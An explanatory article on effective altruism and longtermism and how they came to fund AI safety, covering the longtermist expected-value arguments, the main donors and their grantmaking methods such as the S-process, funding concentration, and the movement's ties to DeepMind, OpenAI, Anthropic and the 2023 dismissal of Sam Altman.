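# Effective altruism, longtermism and AI: the shared funders, institutes, media and forecasters, and the arguments about their influence

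## What effective altruism and longtermism are, and how they came to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Philosophers at Oxford started it around 2009 with a pledge to give money to charities that work. Its donors now also fund research institutes, policy groups, forecasting platforms and journalism concerned with artificial intelligence, and many people who share its ideas work at the leading AI companies. Supporters and critics disagree sharply about how much this network of money, jobs and friendships shapes what the public and governments believe about the risks of AI. The dispute became political in September 2026, when Trump administration officials attacked the movement by name. A month later The Economist gave it a cover and a special issue (Puel 2026, *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme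 efficace ?*).

### From a giving pledge to a test for causes

Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. It had 23 members at its launch and has more than 11,000 today. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes effective altruism as treating charity like a maths problem, in which the donor works out which causes save the most lives per dollar.

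By 2011 the same circle also ran 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the two projects needed a joint legal name. Until then, insiders had called the sort of person they had in mind a "super-hardcore do-gooder". MacAskill (2014) writes in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* that they spent a "painfully long" time choosing the name. Seventeen people voted in December 2011, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won.

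*The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) later split the idea into a research project and a practical one. The research project is to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and the practical project is to act on the results. The definition tentatively treats good as wellbeing and counts everyone's equally. It includes no duty to give anything away. In a 2015 survey, 80% of the movement's leaders opposed including one, and MacAskill also wanted people with very different moral views to be able to join in. Someone can accept the whole definition without having an opinion about AI.

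To choose between causes, effective altruists ask how important a problem is, how tractable it is (how much progress more effort would buy) and how neglected. *Effective Altruism*, an explainer on the blog Thing of Things, points out that this looks like a checklist but is really an equation. Written out, it is:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

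The last term is neglectedness. An extra $100,000 enlarges a $10 million field by 1%, but a $10 billion field by only 0.001%. The test therefore almost inevitably favours unusual causes, as the movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, acknowledges. One of them is AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human values even when their abilities exceed those of humans. According to the introduction, a few thousand researchers work on alignment, while hundreds of thousands or more work to make AI more powerful.

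That settles neglect. The case for AI's importance often leans on a further idea, which many effective altruists hold and many do not.

### The longtermist argument

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines it similarly. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the fullest argument for it.

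The longtermist argument begins with an estimate of how many people are still to come. If humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species, it has about a million years left, or 10,000 centuries. At ten billion lives per century, that makes a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) future people. This cautious figure assumes no space settlement and no conscious software; the main estimate is 10²⁴. The argument also relies on a moral premise, stated by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens.

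The practical case for longtermism depends on people today being able to predictably affect the far future, and most effects of most actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for conditions that last once the world has entered them. Extinction is the obvious example, and its risk is the clearest case of an existential risk, which Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined roughly as a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Rule by a superintelligent AI system, or by a dictator who controls one, might last just as long.

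Suppose someone can cut the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. With 10¹⁴ future people, the expected gain is 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶, equivalent to saving a million lives. With 10²⁴ future people, the same cut is worth 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) had already argued in this way that even small reductions in risk have enormous expected value.

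To estimate the value of spending on AI safety, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would reduce the risk by one in 100,000, which amounts to 100 lives saved per $100 even on their cautious estimate of how many people will live in the future. Malaria bednets, their benchmark for doing good now, save 0.025 lives per $100. On the same cautious estimate, pandemic preparedness saves 0.02 lives per $100 and further asteroid detection saves 0.00003, both fewer than bednets. AI safety spending is far ahead of all three, but Greaves and MacAskill grant that there is no hard quantitative evidence on its cost-effectiveness.

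They also count an objection they call fanaticism among the most likely ways for the argument to fail. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion people has a thousand times the expected value of saving a thousand people for certain. Yet anyone who takes that gamble will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone, and refusing it seems at least permissible. Giving to reduce existential risk looks uncomfortably like the same gamble.

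Greaves and MacAskill reply partly that a rule against fanaticism has problems of its own. In a series of gambles, each could be very slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but offer a far bigger prize. At some point in the series, the rule must let a tiny drop in probability outweigh any increase in the prize, however large, and that seems absurdly timid. They add that the probabilities in question are not so tiny, since people sensibly wear helmets against a one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and one in 100,000 is ten times that. The comparison works for a government, or for a foundation with billions to spend, but much less well for a single donor. At the same rate, a gift of $10,000 buys one chance in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that things are less clear at that level.

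The one in 100,000 is the product of two judgements: how likely an AI catastrophe is, and what share of such catastrophes the billion dollars would prevent. If both figures are only 0.001%, $100 saves 0.001 lives, far fewer than it would if spent on bednets. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination unreasonable, but admit that the issue is contentious. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that published estimates inflate the value of reducing existential risk. They can do so by overlooking background danger. If humanity faces a 10% chance of extinction in every century, it can expect only about ten more centuries and 10¹¹ more people, and the million lives of the worked example shrink to a thousand. The results depend heavily on a few probabilities, which helps explain why longtermists give so much weight to forecasts and expert surveys.

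Some people do not see a loss in lives that never begin, so they think extinction is bad mainly for those who die in it. The Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford institute that published the paper, responds in its *Summary* that a superintelligent AI with the wrong values could make a very large number of future lives go badly, and that preventing this matters on nearly any view. Greaves and Tarsney are more cautious in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, where they point out that the standard arguments support only a minimal longtermism, which concerns a few risks and a few decisions. Those arguments leave open whether the far future should govern nearly every choice.

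### The older worry about intelligent machines

People had worried about intelligent machines long before this, including Alan Turing in 1951. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. Its first aim was to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI, but it soon turned to studying how to make such AI safe. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum about how to reason better. The rationalist community grew around it and was early to worry about advanced AI. Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Ord, the founder of Giving What We Can, was also a researcher there, so the charity pledge and the study of extinction were closely connected in Oxford.

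Both circles used the phrase "effective altruism". In 2003 a contributor to the wiki of SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky ran, wrote a page titled "EffectiveAltruism", which ranked work on the coming of superhuman intelligence above giving to an AIDS charity. *A Name for a Movement?*, by Jeff Kaufman (jefftk), notes that Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 about what it takes to be "an effective altruist". It is unclear whether the people who voted on the movement's name in 2011 knew of these uses, and Yudkowsky has declined credit for coining the term.

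Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, the American charity evaluator whose research many effective altruists follow, took longer to accept the concerns about advanced AI. In May 2012 he published a detailed critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, which became the site's most upvoted article up to then, according to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*. He argued, among other things, that advanced AI might be a tool, like map software that suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user, rather than an agent with aims. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) withdrew much of this critique. He had assumed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, but he gave up that view after he got to know the field, saw how it received *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, and heard reports of a 2015 safety conference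 in Puerto Rico.

Karnofsky's change of mind mattered more than most people's because by then he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned grantmaker. It is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Karnofsky wrote on its blog that his new views had contributed to a significant shift in the organisation's approach. The most careful version of the longtermist argument did not appear until 2021, five years later, though Bostrom and the philosopher Nick Beckstead had published earlier versions by 2013.

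These people helped to build the field of AI safety, which is research and policy work concerned mainly with severe harm from advanced AI. AI ethics is a different field, concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, surveillance and unaccountable decisions.

Effective altruists, longtermists and rationalists overlap a good deal. Nate Soares of MIRI endorsed the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition alongside Ord and Karnofsky, and the movement's online forum runs on LessWrong's software, as GreaterWrong's *Effective altruism* mentions. But a rationalist need not give to charity, and an effective altruist may care only about malaria or caged hens. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He also said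 that global health has for years received much more money. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, adds that many members, even in AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. Both are insiders with a reason to soften the movement's image, although outsiders can test Robinson's claim about money.

People don't have to be longtermists to worry about AI. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from human-level AI was 5%. If we use 5% instead of their 0.1%, keep the guess that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes, and count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, $100 would still save 0.4 lives, sixteen times the bednet figure.

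### Chronology, 2000 to 2026

- 2000: Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute.
- 2002: Bostrom publishes "Existential Risks".
- 2005: The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford.
- 2007: Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld found GiveWell.
- 2009: LessWrong and Giving What We Can start.
- 2011: 80,000 Hours starts; the Centre for Effective Altruism gets its name.
- 2012: Karnofsky criticises the Singularity Institute.
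- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: AI researchers meet in Puerto Rico to discuss safety; OpenAI starts.
- 2016: Karnofsky announces his change of mind.
- 2018: The Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford.
- 2020: Ord publishes *The Precipice*, on existential risk.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found the AI company Anthropic.
- 2022: MacAskill publishes *What We Owe the Future*; the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major EA donor, collapses.
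- 2024: The Future of Humanity Institute closes.
- 2025: The Global Priorities Institute closes; Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- 2026: Trump administration officials attack the movement; Anthropic lists its shares.

### What a tie can show

A tie is a documented connection between two people or organizations. Six kinds recur in this network, and some are much stronger evidence than others.

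| Tie | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Who paid whom, how much and when; how far the recipient depends on one donor | That the donor shaped the findings |
| Shares | A financial interest in a company's success | That the owner acts on that interest |
| Job | Access to an employer's staff and plans, and contacts that may outlast the job | Loyalty to a former employer |
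| Board seat | Formal power over certain decisions | How the member voted, or on whose behalf |
| Family bond | Frequent private contact, often shared finances | Shared opinions, or that either person asked the other for anything |
| Attendance at an event | That two people could have met | That they did meet, or that they agree |

A tie shows that influence was possible, not that it happened. Funders look for people who already agree with them, so the usual mistake with grants is to get the order of events wrong. Coefficient Giving became the largest funder of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2016, according to *Effective altruism in depth*. The center's staff had been working on biological threats since 1998. The money may well explain how much they have done since 2016, but it hardly explains why they took up the subject.

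Donors can still affect a debate by choosing whom to fund. If a rich donor pays only for researchers who hold one opinion, that opinion will have more full-time advocates than it otherwise would, even if nobody changes their mind. Grant records alone cannot show that a donor changed a particular institute's position. That takes further evidence, such as a condition in the contract, or a shift in position that followed the money and did not occur at similar institutes without it. Such evidence is scarce, partly because private donors seldom have to publish their correspondence. A public record that shows no ties to a donor does not establish independence either, because friendships and personal gifts often leave no trace in it.

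## The donors and how they choose what to fund

Most of the money in this network comes from a few people who grew rich in technology. The largest donors by far are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has steadily given smaller amounts. For most of 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried looked likely to join them, until his company collapsed and its new managers asked charities to return the money.

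### Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz and Tuna set up a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. It teamed up with GiveWell to look for causes beyond the health charities that GiveWell studied, and the joint project became Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures supplies most of the money, while Coefficient's staff find, investigate and recommend grants. Coefficient Giving says these grants have totalled over $5 billion since 2014.

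AI was a small part of this at first. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic chapter by Campos and Schiff, puts Open Philanthropy's AI grants at $330 million in total by 2023. That already made it the field's main grantmaker.

In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes, at least 50% more than the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $200 million of that, so Good Ventures still provided roughly four-fifths. Coefficient chose its new name partly to show that it also works with other donors.

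Coefficient Giving's AI funding has grown much faster than its other giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the AI total at $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and forecasts over $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. Yet in March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

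Coefficient gives two main reasons for the hurry. Its staff think that AI able to transform the world may arrive within a few years. They also expect many new donors, including Anthropic's staff, and want organisations to be big enough by then to use the money well. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving.

### How Coefficient's programme officers choose

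Coefficient starts by dividing its budget between causes, which range from farm animals to AI. It aims for an extra dollar to do about as much good in any of its funds. If another dollar for AI safety would do more good than another dollar for malaria, Coefficient should move money to AI safety until that stops being true. Berger calls this a "marginalist" approach. It is hard to carry out because nobody can measure how much a dollar of alignment research lowers the risk of catastrophe, and Coefficient compares grants within a cause more often than across causes.

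Within each cause, programme officers look for things to fund. Some proposals arrive in answer to public calls. Others come from existing grantees, whom the staff now encourage to ask for more. Increasingly, the staff decide that a certain organisation should exist and look for someone to found it. One officer then investigates the proposal and judges whether it would do at least as much good per dollar as other uses of the money. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one other person.

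The donor makes the final decision on what to fund. Good Ventures turns down some kinds of grant that Coefficient's staff like, and Coefficient can then offer them to other donors.

The process can be very fast. Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, wanted to start an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Twelve days after first speaking with him, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million. Government science agencies would normally send a grant of that size to a panel of reviewers, who might catch mistakes that two busy people miss.

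Coefficient accepts the risk because it is short of staff rather than money. Its staff explain in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that finding founders takes far more work per dollar than judging applications, and that they closed one open call to make time for that search. The change probably helps people who already know a programme officer.

### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

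Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which relies on a changing group of outside advisers. Its yearly giving rose from $2 million in 2019 to $41 million in 2024, then fell to $35 million in 2025, according to a copy of its homepage on Longterm Wiki. The total for 2019 through 2025 was about $152 million. For 2026, SFF planned to give $20 million to $40 million, including small new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

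The advisers, or recommenders, use a method called the S-process, with S for "simulation". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* credits Tallinn, Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka and two others with developing it. It works like this:

1. Tallinn settles on between four and twelve recommenders. Twelve took part in 2025: six in a main track, and three each in tracks on fairness and freedom.
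2. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve that shows how much good each further dollar would do. It starts at the value of the first dollar and falls to zero at the point where more money would be useless.
3. The recommenders meet, argue about the applicants on which they disagree, and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, according to how much he values another dollar spent on each one's advice.
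5. A computer program hands out the money in small steps, which were $1,000 each in 2021. Each step goes to the recommender whom Tallinn values most at that point, and from there to the applicant whom that recommender values most. The program updates the curves and repeats this until the money runs out.
6. Tallinn makes any final changes.

Suppose that three groups, Harbour, Lantern and Orchard, apply to a donor who has $350,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Ben. Ana's curves are straight lines:

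| Group | Value of the first dollar, to Ana | Point at which more money is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 10 | $200,000 |
| Lantern | 8 | $400,000 |
| Orchard | 4 | $200,000 |

The units are arbitrary, since only the comparisons matter. Ana's first $40,000 goes to Harbour, because up to that point another dollar there is worth more than 8 to her. After that, the program divides her money so that the next dollar is always worth the same at Harbour as at Lantern. If she directs $250,000, Harbour gets $100,000 and Lantern gets $150,000. The next dollar is then worth 5 at both:

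Harbour: 10 × (1 − 100/200) = 5

Lantern: 8 × (1 − 150/400) = 5

Ana directs nothing to Orchard, because she values even its first dollar at only 4. Ben thinks Orchard is excellent and values its first dollar at 10, with the value falling in a straight line to zero at $250,000. He never values a dollar to either of the other two above 3, so all of the $100,000 he directs goes to Orchard.

How much each recommender directs depends on the donor's own curves, which show how much the donor values each further dollar given through that recommender. Say the donor has $350,000 to give and values the first dollar through Ana at 10 and the first through Ben at 7, and that both values fall by 1 for every $50,000. The first $150,000 then goes through Ana alone. The remaining $200,000 goes equally through both, so Ana directs $250,000 and Ben $100,000.

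Orchard gets $100,000 because one person liked it, whereas a committee that needed both votes would have given it nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows something similar in practice. Principles of Intelligence, a research group formerly known as PIBBSS, got just over $1 million from the freedom track and only $12,000 from the main track. MIRI's $1.6 million also came almost entirely from the freedom track, but here the reason was at least partly that MIRI's president and chief executive were both main-track recommenders, and recommenders can't fund a group if they have a conflict of interest.

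The donor's curves can also greatly change the outcome of a round. The fund expected to direct $2 million to $4 million through the freedom track in 2025 but directed $14 million, nearly as much as through the main track. The fund recommended $34.3 million in total, including $9.7 million in matching pledges, which recipients get only if they raise money elsewhere.

A weakness of the S-process is that its arithmetic gives applicants a good reason to present big plans. Suppose Harbour persuades Ana that it could use $400,000 instead of $200,000, with the first dollar still worth 10. Its line now falls half as fast, and its share of her $250,000 rises from $100,000 to about $156,000, at Lantern's expense. Careful recommenders can correct for this, but doing so takes time. The fund expects recommenders to spend about 30 hours on all the applications, and the latest round had more than 200. A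 four-time recommender writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the process "was clearly breaking down" under that number.

Habryka has opened the same method to other donors. When several of them want to fund the same group, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, as Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) explains. If a donor with $10 million wants to give a project up to $100,000 and a donor with $5 million wants to give it up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000, with the first donor paying about $67,000 and the second about $33,000. The second donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Evaluators earn 2% of the money donors give on their advice, which pays them for their time but also gives them a reason to recommend spending.

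### Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors but also runs its own funds. The barrister Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 list of the field's donors.

The Long-Term Future Fund is much smaller. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, often to individuals and new projects that bigger donors would find too small to investigate. The bulletin puts its giving at about $3 million a year, a rough guess because the fund has not published a payout report for a long time. The fund also planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons.

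### The FTX Future Fund

When Bankman-Fried was a student, MacAskill suggested that he get rich and give the money away, and he made that his plan. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. In February 2022 its charitable foundation launched the Future Fund to support projects that might improve humanity's long-run prospects. Beckstead ran it, and MacAskill advised it. They hoped to give at least $100 million in the first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, which would have been more than Open Philanthropy had ever given in a year.

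The fund relied partly on regranting, in which it gave chosen individuals a budget to make grants on its behalf. Budgets ran from about $250,000 to a few million dollars. When a regrantor proposed a grant, the fund's staff checked it for legal problems, conflicts of interest and possible harm, and usually approved it if they found none. Regrantors were supposed to know about promising people and projects that a small central team would not hear of.

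By the end of June 2022, according to its own update, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Regrantors chose 168 of them, worth only about $31 million. Another 69, worth $26 million, came from an open call for applications. The fund's staff picked the other 25, worth $73 million, so a handful of people still decided where more than half the money went. By September the fund had committed about $160 million.

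On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in a digital token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them all because Alameda had taken billions of dollars of their deposits. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

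Some grantees had made plans around money that never came, and others risked having to return money they had already received. American bankruptcy law lets administrators sue to recover certain payments made in the two years before a company fails. Someone who sold the company something at a fair price can usually keep the payment, but a charity gave nothing in return, so having acted in good faith may not protect it.

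FTX's new managers soon invited recipients to return donations. Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed in 2023 to pay back about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

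The collapse also left the field more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants that month and then raised its standard for funding, because it now had to cover a field that had expected two very large donors. The collapse still affects how charities think about new money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that Anthropic sells a real product, so administrators would have no similar reason to claw back its employees' gifts, even if the company's value collapsed.

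### How concentrated the money is

The *AI safety funder bulletin* allows a rough calculation. Its figures cover AI safety only, and many are estimates:

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
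| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **541** | **1,780** |

Coefficient's share was 74% in 2025. The table omits the Long-Term Future Fund and one other small fund because it is unclear which year their figures cover, but including them would lower Coefficient's share by only about two points. In 2026 its share should fall to about 56%, even though its giving should more than double. That forecast is shaky, partly because the figure for Longview is double what Longview gave in the first half of the year.

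The list counts some money twice, since one fund may pass money to another. Moskovitz and Tallinn both planned to put money into Lightcone Commons, so a group that receives grants from three funds may depend on two people. The list also leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety, and it probably misses some private donors. In 2025 Coefficient estimated that philanthropy for climate change, at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be well under half. The list and Coefficient's estimate clearly don't count the same things, so 74% is best read as Coefficient's share of giving by the field's specialist donors.

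### Whether AI or global health gets more

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that AI safety now dominates the movement's spending. The grants database it uses shows roughly $840 million from Coefficient in 2025. Nearly $490 million of that (58%) went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, while about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. These figures seem to contradict what Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said about global health in the interview eNCA carried.

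The database omits $160 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed that year. Even if all of the missing money went to global health, that area's total would be $310 million, still far below $490 million, so Jacobin's conclusion about Coefficient holds.

Robinson was talking about the whole movement, though, and much of its money for global health comes from people who give through GiveWell. GiveWell raised about $415 million in 2024. If roughly $100 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, other donors gave about $315 million. If they gave the same again in 2025, adding Coefficient's $150 million brings the total for global health to about $465 million. That is more than the $351 million that Coefficient reports for AI safety, but slightly less than the $490 million for all long-term risks, and less than the $541 million that the whole list of AI safety funders gave.

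So the answer for 2025 depends on what one counts. Robinson's claim is better supported for earlier years, because GiveWell raised more in 2024 alone than Open Philanthropy had given for AI in all the years up to 2023. But he is very probably wrong about 2026. Coefficient has allocated $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for the year and expects to give over $1 billion to AI safety. Other donors and Coefficient's other health grants would have to supply more than $825 million to make up the difference.

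### The call for more funders

Coefficient Giving itself thinks the field needs more donors. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that Coefficient and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of the money and that other donors could correct their blind spots. Coefficient says, for example, that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive, and was glad that a smaller fund had moved earlier. Its spending on such research then more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

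Good Ventures is also a poor fit for some recipients. It does not want to fund certain conservative groups that work on AI policy. Critics say this discourages people from working with the political right, while Coefficient's staff reply that they can find donors for such work but few good proposals. According to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, a post from late 2024, many think tanks outside the United States don't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. The post also describes agent foundations, a branch of theory about how goal-directed systems reason, as mostly below Open Philanthropy's bar for funding. Tallinn's recommenders did fund some of this work in 2025.

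Other grantees want to avoid depending on one donor. If a think tank takes no more than half its money from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Partly for this reason, Coefficient claims it can usually offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

Coefficient has an interest in saying so, because it advises such donors and was working with more than 20 of them on AI safety by October 2025. If they all follow its advice, the field will have more donors but hardly any more independent opinions about what to fund. Transformer makes the same point about Anthropic's employees, although Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

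Independent opinions matter more here than in most philanthropy, because donors can seldom tell whether their grants worked. Campos and Schiff compare the field with environmental charities, which can measure water quality or carbon emissions, whereas nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a grant prevented. Donors rely instead on indirect signs, and which signs they trust depends on what they already believe about AI. A donor with a mistaken view may therefore fund the wrong things for years. Campos and Schiff also report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", in which funders and researchers share ideas and habits of thought. Campos himself founded SaferAI, for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $311,000 in 2025.

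Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant when it was a young non-profit. Critics in the field say the money helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so made the world more dangerous. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, perhaps slightly earlier than planned, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say over safety. Later events can't settle what would have happened without the grant.

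## Shares, board seats and family ties with AI companies

Several donors who fund AI safety research have also owned stakes in the companies whose products worry them. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant that came with a board seat, and Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic in its first two years. DeepMind's ties of this kind ended in 2014 and most of OpenAI's ended in 2023, but Anthropic still has many.

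### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Tallinn, who had started to worry about AI after reading Yudkowsky, invested early and joined the board. He has said he makes such investments partly to get close to the people building AI and argue for caution. Legg already shared this concern, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

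Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, which ended Tallinn's stake and his board seat. The founders reportedly asked Google for an ethics board as a condition of the sale, but nobody has shown that Tallinn prompted the request. He had access to DeepMind for a few years and presumably made a profit.

### OpenAI's grant and the seat that came with it

In March 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit, Open Philanthropy announced a grant to it of $30 million over three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement, and he and one other director oversaw safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

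The announcement also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers could take these ties into account when judging the grant, but the conflict of interest remained.

OpenAI later said that its non-profit had received about $130 million in donations, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant supplied nearly a quarter of the total. The grant would have been only 3% of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders announced in 2015. Its larger share of the money received somewhat weakens the defence that OpenAI would have found the funding elsewhere.

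It is hard to tell what Karnofsky achieved on the board. While he was a member, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The Amodeis and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. Karnofsky, by then Daniela Amodei's husband, left OpenAI's board in 2021.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days, Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had voted against him had lost their seats.

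Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who had invested in OpenAI, blamed Altman's dismissal on the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Two of the four directors who voted for it had clear ties to the movement. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, then joined a research centre at Georgetown University that started with a $55 million Open Philanthropy grant. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a trustee of the British arm of Effective Ventures.

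The other two are harder to fit into this explanation. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, worried about advanced AI but had no known job or grant from the movement. Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. This connects him to the donor but is little evidence of his philosophy. The board had six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, so the dismissal needed the votes of all four other members, and either Sutskever or D'Angelo could have stopped it. D'Angelo was the only one of the four whom Altman's side accepted on the new board.

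Later accounts mostly concern Altman's honesty. In a 2024 interview Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. In it he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who had no known tie to the movement either.

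Toner and Sutskever have an obvious reason to defend their votes, but people on the other side largely agree that the dispute was not about safety. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for about three days before Altman returned, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, blamed a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

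Effective altruism may better explain how far the directors were willing to go. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that the dismissal could destroy the company, Toner replied that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Few directors of an ordinary company would say that. But OpenAI's charter put its duty to humanity first, so a director could have reached the same view from the charter alone. Sutskever also testified that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, which would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. The talks came to nothing, but they show that the directors considered Anthropic when they needed help.

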